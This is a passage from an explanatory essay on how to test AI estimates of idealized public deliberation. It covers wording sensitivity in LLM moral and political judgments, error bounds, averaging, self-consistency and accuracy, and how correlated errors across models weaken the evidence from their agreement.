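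Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested several of these changes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four language models to decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When they ran the same prompt three times, the verdicts failed to match in 4 to 13 percent of disputes, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is no more than repetition alone would explain. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent, although it added no facts. Dropping the list of verdicts and letting the models give free advice changed 55 percent. Part of that may be measurement error, because another model sorted the advice into verdicts, and human annotators agreed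 on only 66 percent of such cases.

An estimator can also be too stable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios with small edits. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the edit changed to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, human ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. A model like this would do well on a test of rewording because its ratings barely respond to the changed words, even when they change the meaning. Stability is therefore better evidence when the same estimator's ratings do change with the meaning.

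### When two wordings may not ask the same thing

Some pairs of wordings are hard to classify. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers moved an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that favours the term.

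Someone might reasonably answer the two versions differently, even though both terms refer to the same people and the policy question is the same, because "illegal" also describes those people as lawbreakers. A difference in answers is therefore not clearly a failure of stability. The researchers themselves say that the terms are not strictly equivalent.

A change of wording can affect what idealized deliberation would conclude only if the deliberators read the changed words. If the term "illegal immigrants" appears only in the user's prompt, they never see it. They have full information about the same people and the same policy whichever term the user chooses, so the target result is the same. If the term appears in the statement they vote on, some of them might reject the statement for its wording while accepting the policy, and the target result could change.

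Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings may also have changed the case being judged. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict, but the paper concedes that a new point of view can change how intentional an act seems. It is safest to decide whether two wordings are equivalent before looking at the answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose what to protect, had two other AI models separately judge whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Its results held up on 262 matched prompts, but the paper notes that other rewordings could still have an effect.

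### The half-gap bound

Suppose two wordings are equivalent, so that both have the same true answer t, and an AI answers p to one and q to the other. Let d be the gap between p and q. The gap is also the difference between the two errors, because t cancels:

p − q = (p − t) − (q − t)

As with complement pairs, the sizes of the two errors must total at least d, so they can't both be below d/2:

larger error ≥ d/2

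If an AI answers 70 percent to one wording of a question and 50 percent to another, at least one answer is wrong by 10 points or more. Both are wrong by 10 points if the correct answer is 60 percent. If it is 45 percent, the errors are 25 and 5 points.

With more than two wordings, the highest and lowest answers give the strongest lower bound on the largest error. Estimator B's answers ranged from 35 to 60, so at least one was wrong by at least 12.5 points. Estimator A's gap was zero, so its bound was also zero, even though its error was 25 points. A small gap puts no upper limit on error. Two answers of 70 are correct if the truth is 70, but wrong by 70 points if the truth is zero.

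The same bound applies to verdicts as to computer programs that give different outputs. The error rate, averaged over both wordings, is at least half the rate of changed verdicts. If each Reddit dispute has one right verdict regardless of who tells the story, a change rate of 24.3 percent means that at least 12 percent of the verdicts are wrong.

The same reasoning applies to format. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's mean answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so in at least one order the model was off by an average of at least 0.10. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five much larger models on questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the options, or asking for words instead of numbers, often had a larger effect than 0.114, the standard deviation between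 countries on the same questions. A researcher who wanted to know which country's values a model's answers match could get different results by reversing the scale.

### What averaging removes

A developer whose estimator gives scattered answers can average them. If the wordings are independent random draws from a large pool, the variance of the average of n answers is the variance of a single answer divided by n. The bias is the same in every draw on average, so it stays:

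mean squared error of the average = bias squared + variance / n

For an estimator with a bias of 10 points and a variance of 64, the error falls like this:

| Wordings averaged | Bias squared | Remaining variance | Mean squared error | Its square root, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 10.0 |

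By the last row, the average hardly changes from one set of 64 wordings to the next, but it is still about 10 points off.

What counts as bias also depends on which wordings are in the pool. If every wording calls the policy a "tax on drivers", any effect of that phrase is part of the bias. Adding wordings that call it a "clean-air charge" turns some of that effect into noise, which averaging reduces, but the two phrases may not shift answers equally. In experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded terms and premises from one side moved answers 0.74 points from the answer to a neutrally worded survey question, while those from the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. Averaging the two would give a result about a quarter of a point from the neutral question's answer, which may itself be wrong.

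### Repetition on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure how often an AI is wrong when it keeps giving the same answer, provided an answer key exists. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each used their own prompts to put assigned questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question. The 265,000 answers were to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

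Ding measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. These are the results on the science questions:

| Model | Most common answer correct | At least 80 percent of answers agree | Most common answer wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
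| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the same answer most often but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. These figures imply that, with 80 percent agreement as the pass mark, GPT-4.1 passed on about 83 percent of the questions it got right and 71 percent of those it got wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raised the chance that its answer was correct only from 48 to 52 percent. When the smaller model reasoned step by step, it passed on about 73 percent of the questions it got right and 39 percent of those it got wrong, so a pass raised the chance from 58 to 72 percent.

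Many of the errors also persisted when runners reworded the questions. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner, although the runners wrote their own prompts. Format mattered more than wording. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 settled on the same option in every order for only 56 percent of the questions, and the mini model did so for 35 percent. Some of the apparent confidence was therefore a preference for certain positions on the list.

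A smaller test of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question, showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the science questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 percent of its high-agreement answers. All these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a few of the science questions have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, so the exact error rates can't be assumed to hold for current models.

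Repetition was still somewhat useful. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, more self-consistent answers were more often correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. This signal was most useful for mid-sized models, whose answers still varied on hard questions. Stopping once a consensus had formed also saved computation, reducing the samples needed per question from 50 to about 20 with no increase in error. Repetition is well suited to deciding when to stop, because whether another 30 samples would change the most common answer depends only on how the model behaves.

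### How far answers to value questions move

Moral and political questions usually have no answer key, so most studies can report only how much the answers change when the wording does. By 2024, several studies had found that language models' survey answers changed with the order of the options and with typing errors that don't affect human answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) review this work and also ask Llama 2, a small model from 2023, whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the model's apparent moral preferences.

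Newer models often give more stable verdicts when a scenario is reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a precise rate. The five models also disagreed on 21 of the study's 100 scenarios. If those scenarios have right answers, at least one model was wrong on each of them, even if its verdicts were stable under rewording.

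Contested terms are a harder test. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments, switching terms reversed which side of an issue a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2 percent for three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9 percent. Most models gave much the same multiple-choice answers across five repetitions of each prompt, so a tester who only repeated the question would have missed these reversals.

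A model's answer can also depend on which option the question's wording assigns to "yes". *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, while the human participants did not. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when asked whether the city should introduce the charge and when asked whether it should drop the idea.

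Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation in political answers as the choice of model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this may be because a model asked in Turkish who owns disputed islands in the Aegean relies on Turkish texts, while one asked in Greek relies on Greek texts. An estimate of what a specified group of deliberators would conclude should not depend on the language of the prompt. In the second study, nine models kept their position under every method of prompting in 118 of 216 cases. The methods included adding a counterargument, so not every change of position in the other 98 is a failure.

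### Quality checks for simulated opinions

A tester can reword a prompt and see whether an AI still passes a consistency check. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) did this in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* as part of a set of tests meant to be run before anyone pays for a large survey. They asked nine models to rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women or as the average person. They used four different prompts for the average person.

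| Test | What the model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Place the average rating between the men's and the women's | Held for at least 80 percent of claims in 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and for at least 90 percent in 2 |
| Strong consistency | Give average ratings that fit one fixed mix of men and women across a topic | 19 of 96 combinations passed |
| Expected differences | Show no gender gap on claims like "A circle is round", but show one on claims about abortion | None of the nine models did both |
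| Survey differences | Match the gender gaps in a small survey of real people | Every model differed significantly on at least four of ten topics |

Passing depended partly on the prompt. On claims about illegal immigration, GPT-4.1 passed both consistency tests with one of the four prompts and failed with the other three. A developer who had tried only the passing prompt would have reported a pass.

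Some failures of the weak test may be minor. Most of the newer models understated the differences between men and women on divisive topics, and when the ratings for the two simulated groups are nearly the same, a little noise can push the average outside the range between them. The failures to match the survey are more serious. For example, GPT-5-mini's gender gap on abortion differed from the survey's by 1.89 points on the six-point scale.

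A model that did well on one test could do poorly on another. After the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings, it passed both tests of group differences on every topic. But it met only 19 percent of the thresholds for weak consistency, compared with 44 percent for ordinary prompting. A developer choosing between the two by weak consistency alone would have rejected the fine-tuned model, even though it matched people better.

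### Whether the instability belongs to the target

The half-gap bound assumes that both wordings have the same true answer. One objection is that deliberators respond to framing too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites research showing that people's moral judgments shift with how outcomes are framed and how emotionally vivid a case is. Perhaps 45 percent of deliberators would support the city's charge if the organizers presented it as a cost to drivers, and 55 percent if they presented it as a clean-air measure. An estimator that answered 45 and 55 would then be right both times, but the bound would wrongly imply an error.

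The Reddit experiments give this objection some support, because verdicts changed most often in the unclear cases. When a model had originally blamed nobody, altering the story changed its verdict 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it had blamed only the other party. Deliberators may also waver on questions with no settled answer.

If so, an estimator should report the spread. If a user asks about the charge without specifying a framing, it should answer that support would be between 45 and 55 percent, depending on how the organizers present the charge. The stability requirement still applies, but to this range instead of a single number, so the range should be the same however the user words the request. If the estimator tells one user 45 percent and another 55, neither learns that the framing determines whether a majority supports the charge.

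When rewording a prompt changes an AI's estimate, the AI may be unreliable, or the deliberators' conclusion may itself depend on the wording. To distinguish these, a tester can quote the exact statement and briefing the deliberators would receive and reword only the rest of the prompt. Framing effects among the deliberators then can't explain a change in the estimate, because the text they would see is the same. They also can't explain a change caused by reordering the AI's own answer options, which the deliberators wouldn't see.

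The tester can then change the quoted statement and ask the AI directly whether the two versions would lead to different results. If the AI says they would not, but its separate estimates are 10 points apart, its answers show that the estimator is at fault.

A more independent test is to give each version to a random half of a group of real people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of AI models as survey respondents, cites evidence that language models react to changes of wording that don't affect people, but also that simulations with them have predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. The test therefore has to use the particular wordings in question. If the two halves differ by about as much as the AI's two estimates, and in the same direction, a real framing effect is a plausible explanation for the gap between the estimates. If people answer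 both versions alike, the gap more likely comes from the AI.

Even a real framing effect might not survive idealized deliberation. Deliberators with full information would know that "a cost to drivers" and "a clean-air measure" describe the same charge, and with unlimited time they would hear both descriptions. A framing effect in a survey, or after a weekend of discussion, is therefore a better reason for estimates of short deliberations to change with the wording than for estimates of idealized deliberation to do so.

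## What agreement would show if models erred independently

Besides rewording a question, a tester can put it to several models and see whether they agree. Madur's five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. Agreement like this can be very strong evidence, but only under conditions that are hard to confirm.

The argument from agreement assumes that each model is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the models' errors are independent given the truth. This independence means that, among questions with the same right answer, a model is no more likely to be wrong when another model is wrong. If both assumptions hold and the models agree, their shared answer is probably right, because it would be wrong only if the models had all made the same mistake independently.

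### Three models that are each right 70 percent of the time

Suppose three models predict whether the deliberators would approve the city's charge on cars. Approval and rejection are equally likely beforehand, and each model is right 70 percent of the time, whichever the answer is. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they are unanimous, the probability that they are right is

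0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

If the three models always err together, they are unanimous on every question and still right only 70 percent of the time, so consulting the second and third adds nothing. Even if their errors are independent, agreement supports an answer only when the models are better than chance. If each were right half the time, a unanimous answer would also be right half the time, and if each were right 30 percent of the time, a unanimous answer would be right only about 7 percent of the time.

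Shared errors matter even when they are rare. Suppose that on 10 percent of questions, all the models give the same answer for the same reason, such as a claim that appears throughout their training data, and that this answer is right 70 percent of the time. On the other 90 percent, they err independently. Each model is still right 70 percent of the time overall.

| Number of models, all agreeing | Probability of being right if errors are always independent | Probability if models share an answer on 10 percent of questions |
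|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.70 |

Twenty independent models with this accuracy would almost never be unanimous. If twenty do agree, the question is almost certainly one of those with a shared answer, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's opinion. Someone who assumed independence would instead be nearly certain that the answer was correct.

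### Computing accuracy without an answer key

These calculations assume a known accuracy of 70 percent, but nobody knows how accurate a model is about idealized deliberation. If the models' errors are independent, though, a tester can work out each model's accuracy from the answers alone.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate sources' error rates without knowing the right answers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual procedure. It starts with guesses at the right answers, often from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each source's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. This procedure can settle on a poor solution, so later researchers looked for more direct calculations.

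*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the following calculation for three models. Each "yes" counts as +1 and each "no" as −1, both in the models' answers and in the unknown right answers. Multiplying a model's answer by the right answer gives +1 if the model is right and −1 if it is wrong. If model 1 is right with probability p1, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", this product averages p1 − (1 − p1) = 2p1 − 1.

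Now multiply the answers of models 1 and 2 together, and let r12 be the average of this product over many questions. No answer key is necessary, since the product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average is the product of the two models' own averages:

r12 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying r12 by r13 and dividing by r23 cancels everything that involves models 2 and 3:

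(2p1 − 1)² = r12 × r13 / r23

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and models 2 and 3 on 62 percent. Then r12 is 0.48, r13 is 0.32 and r23 is 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so model 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The corresponding formulas give 80 percent for model 2 and 70 percent for model 3.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make model 1 right only 10 percent of the time. Researchers, including Platanios and colleagues, choose the sign by assuming that most of the models do better than chance.

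The method works even when a model's accuracy differs between questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no". Parisi and colleagues rank models by the average of those two accuracies. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, recover both accuracies for each model. To do this, they use the answers of models three at a time to infer how many of the right answers are "yes". They prove that the error in that inference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the error. If models' errors were independent, a developer could therefore measure accuracy on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer.

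### How shared errors defeat the formula

If all three models reversed their answers on 30 percent of the questions, chosen without regard to who was right, the product of any two models' answers would stay the same, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. The three averages would not change, so the formula would give the same results as before, even though the models would be much less accurate. Model 1 would be right on 90 percent of the unchanged questions and 10 percent of the reversed ones, which is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 percent overall.

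| Model | Accuracy from the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 70% | 58% |

More questions would make the estimate of 90 percent more precise, but no closer to 66 percent. More models of the same kind wouldn't bring it closer either.

The formula measures how well each model tracks whatever the models have in common. If they all report present opinion with independent errors, and deliberation would reverse the majority on 30 percent of questions, the result is exactly this table. In that case, Model 1's 90 percent is its accuracy about present opinion. Reversals could easily be this common, since the winning option changed on eight of the thirteen issues in the deliberative polls that List and colleagues analysed.

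Parisi and colleagues considered a related case, in which a "cartel" of sources tracks a target of its own instead of the truth. If the cartel is a small minority, it leaves a recognizable pattern in the correlations between sources, and their method for combining answers can largely withstand the cartel's influence. But their equations imply that if every source belongs to the cartel, the correlations look the same as those of honest, independent sources, and the method's results are accurate about the cartel's target.

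When only some of the models share errors, the formula can also rank the models in the wrong order. In the original example, before the reversals, models 2 and 3 might have similar training and so tend to make the same mistakes. If they agreed on 80 percent of questions instead of 62, with each model exactly as accurate as before, r23 would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. The formula would then give 75 percent for model 1, 97 percent for model 2 and 82 percent for model 3. The best model would appear to be the worst because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

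Researchers can sometimes correct for shared errors. Chen and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy from many sets of three models and take the median, which works if only a small proportion of the pairs share errors. In a test on real data with probable dependencies, this raised the score of a system trained without labels from 64.8 to 68.1, compared with 71.8 for one that used the right answers. However, if all the models share an influence, the estimates from every set of three are wrong in the same way, so the median is wrong too.

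Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, developed a way to find groups of sources that share errors without using an answer key. They were partly motivated by a competition to detect mutations in DNA, where programs from different laboratories fell into groups with strongly correlated errors. They write that with such groups, the inference from high correlation to high accuracy "breaks down completely". Their method finds a group by comparing it with sources outside it, so it can't expose an error that every source shares. They also note that when all the sources depend on a single hidden variable, that variable could be the truth. We can't tell from the answers alone whether it is the truth or something else, such as present opinion.

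### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his reasoning that a false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so several false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one.

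Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. Three independent witnesses each name the culprit 10 percent of the time and otherwise name one of the other 99 at random. All three name the culprit with probability 0.001, and all three name the same innocent person with probability about 0.00007. If they agree, the person they name is guilty with probability about 0.93, even though each witness is wrong 90 percent of the time. Three independent models that are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question are about as likely to be right when they agree.

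Estimating the percentage of people who would support something resembles this case, since there are about a hundred whole numbers to choose from. If three models all answer 62 percent, their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Lewis's argument assumes that no false story is especially tempting. If a well-known poll puts present support at 70 percent, three models may all answer 70 even if deliberation would lead to a different figure.

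Lewis thought each witness needed some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proves Lewis right, building on an earlier argument by Michael Huemer. A report that is just as likely when its content is false as when it is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, so it provides no evidence. Multiplying the ratios of any number of such independent reports still gives 1 to 1, so their agreement provides no evidence either. In the example, witnesses who name the culprit only 1 percent of the time are guessing, and if three of them agree, the chance that they are right is still 1 percent.

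William Roche objects to the proof, arguing that when BonJour denied that witnesses need credibility, he meant only that their reports could be as likely to be false as true. Such a report can still be evidence if it raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 1 percent to 50 percent. Ted Poston objects that BonJour's position fails only because Olsson expresses it in terms of probability. Neither objection helps someone calculate from agreement how likely an AI's estimate is to be right.

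Olsson also requires some independence. Agreement between witnesses who just copy one another shows nothing, although a slight influence of one on another only weakens the evidence. He counts reports as independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it reports. Estimates of an idealized deliberation seem unable to meet this standard, because a deliberation that never takes place can't influence anyone. An AI can estimate the result accurately only by learning about what would determine it, such as the relevant facts, the available arguments and how people respond to them. If several models learn about these from much the same text, an omission or slant in that text can mislead them all.

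Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) analysed a related condition, that whether one source is reliable has no bearing on whether another is. Suppose each of three models has a 40 percent chance of being reliable, meaning that it predicts the deliberation perfectly, and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random. Each is then right 70 percent of the time. If their reliability is independent, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.93, as before. If a common design makes all three reliable or all three unreliable, the probability falls to 0.86. It falls to 0.70 in that second case if unreliable models all give the answer that present opinion favours, instead of separate random answers, and present opinion matches the result of deliberation half the time. Agreement is then no evidence that the models are reliable, because they would agree whether they were reliable or not.

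### Ruling out other explanations of agreement

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He found the same motion in the pollen of other plants and then in powdered minerals. These experiments shared most of their equipment and conditions, so a flaw in one would probably have affected the others. They were still informative, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. If the movement came from a life force in the pollen, for example, the powdered minerals should have stayed still.

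On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts that it will give the same result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it won't. Suppose three models answer that the deliberators would approve the city's charge. The models may be tracking what the deliberators would conclude, or they may be reporting present opinion, which also favours the charge. If these explanations are equally likely, and a fourth model with similar training would answer "approve" 95 percent of the time under either one, its agreement leaves them equally likely.

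A tester would learn more from an estimator that had no access to current opinion, such as a model trained without text about road charges and given only the deliberators' briefing. If it would output "approve" 90 percent of the time under the first explanation and 40 percent under the second, its agreement would raise the probability of the first from 50 to 69 percent. A different comparison would be needed to rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that all four models favour environmental policies in general.

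Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most agreement between scientific models. Molecules in the water can explain why pollen moves, but a fact about the world can explain a computer model's output only together with the claim that the model is adequate for the question. Two models with incompatible assumptions often can't both be adequate unless those assumptions don't affect the result, in which case the models were bound to agree anyway.

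Harris illustrates both possibilities with a murder investigation. In one room, everybody has agreed in advance to give the same answer, whether or not they saw the crime, so questioning a second person is pointless. In the other room, at most one person saw the murder. If the investigator knows that somebody did, and everyone independently names the same suspect, then the real witness must have named that suspect too, even if the investigator can't tell who that is. Schupbach's account can't explain why this agreement is convincing, because they can't all have seen the murder.

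The second room suggests another use for agreement between estimators. A developer could simulate deliberation under several incompatible theories of how people change their minds. If the developer knows that at least one of the theories is adequate, and all the simulations give the same result, they can rely on that result without knowing which theory is adequate. The difficulty is justifying the assumption that at least one of them is.

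### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses agreement to reward forecasters when nobody will ever learn the answer. It divides forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

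Less useful strategies can also be stable. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. They could all answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers propose including someone who always does the careful work and making sure the others know it. They also assume that careful forecasters will expect one another to reach the same answer.

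The researchers tested the method on questions that did have answers, asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. On the main measure of accuracy, people who competed to match a panel of expert forecasters did about as well as people who competed to match the real outcomes, and better than a group with no incentive to be accurate. Those matching the panel did slightly worse than those matching real outcomes on a second measure, which covered their whole range of predictions. This is good evidence that the method motivates people. However, the expert panel was also competing to match the real outcomes, so the truth still influenced the rewards indirectly. That could not happen with an idealized deliberation, because no panel could compete to match its real result.

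The theory behind the method assumes that each forecaster receives independent information that is right on average. If everyone's information is off by the same amount, they can still predict one another just as well. Suppose true support after deliberation would be 45 percent, but every other forecaster answers 70. A forecaster who also answers 70 gets a perfect score, while one who correctly answers 45 misses by 25 points and loses the prize. Forecasters can also easily coordinate on present opinion, much like the result of a quick search in the pandemic example.

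In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market where forecasters take turns instead. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds private information and states a new probability. After every forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The market pays each of the others according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the true answer. For example, a forecaster who moves the probability from 60 to 70 percent gains if the final forecast is 80 percent and loses if it is 50 percent. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so the final forecast should be the best available substitute for the true answer.

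Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same probabilities, that those probabilities correctly describe how their information relates to the outcome, and that their pieces of information are independent given the outcome. The argument from agreement and the formula for accuracy also rely on that last assumption.

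The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) distinguishes this design from an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price. It describes such a market as a bubble, since nothing outside the market gives the price a value. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate did pay out at its final prices, after the replications took too long, and its predictions were right 75 percent of the time. But the traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a market would be if traders knew that no result would come.

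Everyone in a market on idealized deliberation would know this from the start. If the forecasters all overestimate how closely present opinion matches what deliberators would conclude, each new poll moves the price closer to present opinion, and the forecasters who move it there profit.

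## How often AI models share the same errors

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often models share mistakes on questions with known answers.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

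When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random picks would.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are easy to mistake for the right answer, for people as well as models. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on agreement will be misled when the models all choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading others against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct.

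Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger agreement among 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 305 four-option questions, the models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

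Some of the hardest questions in that test depended on a document the models had not received, or on a court ruling made after their training. Estimates of idealized deliberation may have a similar weakness. If nobody has yet made the decisive argument about the city's charge, it is missing from every model's training data.

### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

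The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose three perfect forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Each has an error of −0.5 after heads and +0.5 after tails, so their errors correlate perfectly although none of them has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between Spiro's models must come from chance in the same way. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, so they may not be comparable.

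The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. They also tended to overestimate most on the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, both the models and the earlier forecasters were about 25 points too high. Across five topics, the models' errors and the forecasters' errors correlated at 0.87. Five topics are too few to prove much, but if models do inherit people's errors, they are likely to share a bias towards what people already believe. That bias would be especially damaging when the task is to estimate how deliberation would change those beliefs.

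### How many independent models a panel is worth

A standard formula converts the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of independent models. Suppose k models have errors with the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors correlates at ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

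variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent models, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that this is a version of what survey statisticians call the design effect. For Spiro's three forecasters, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.3 here.

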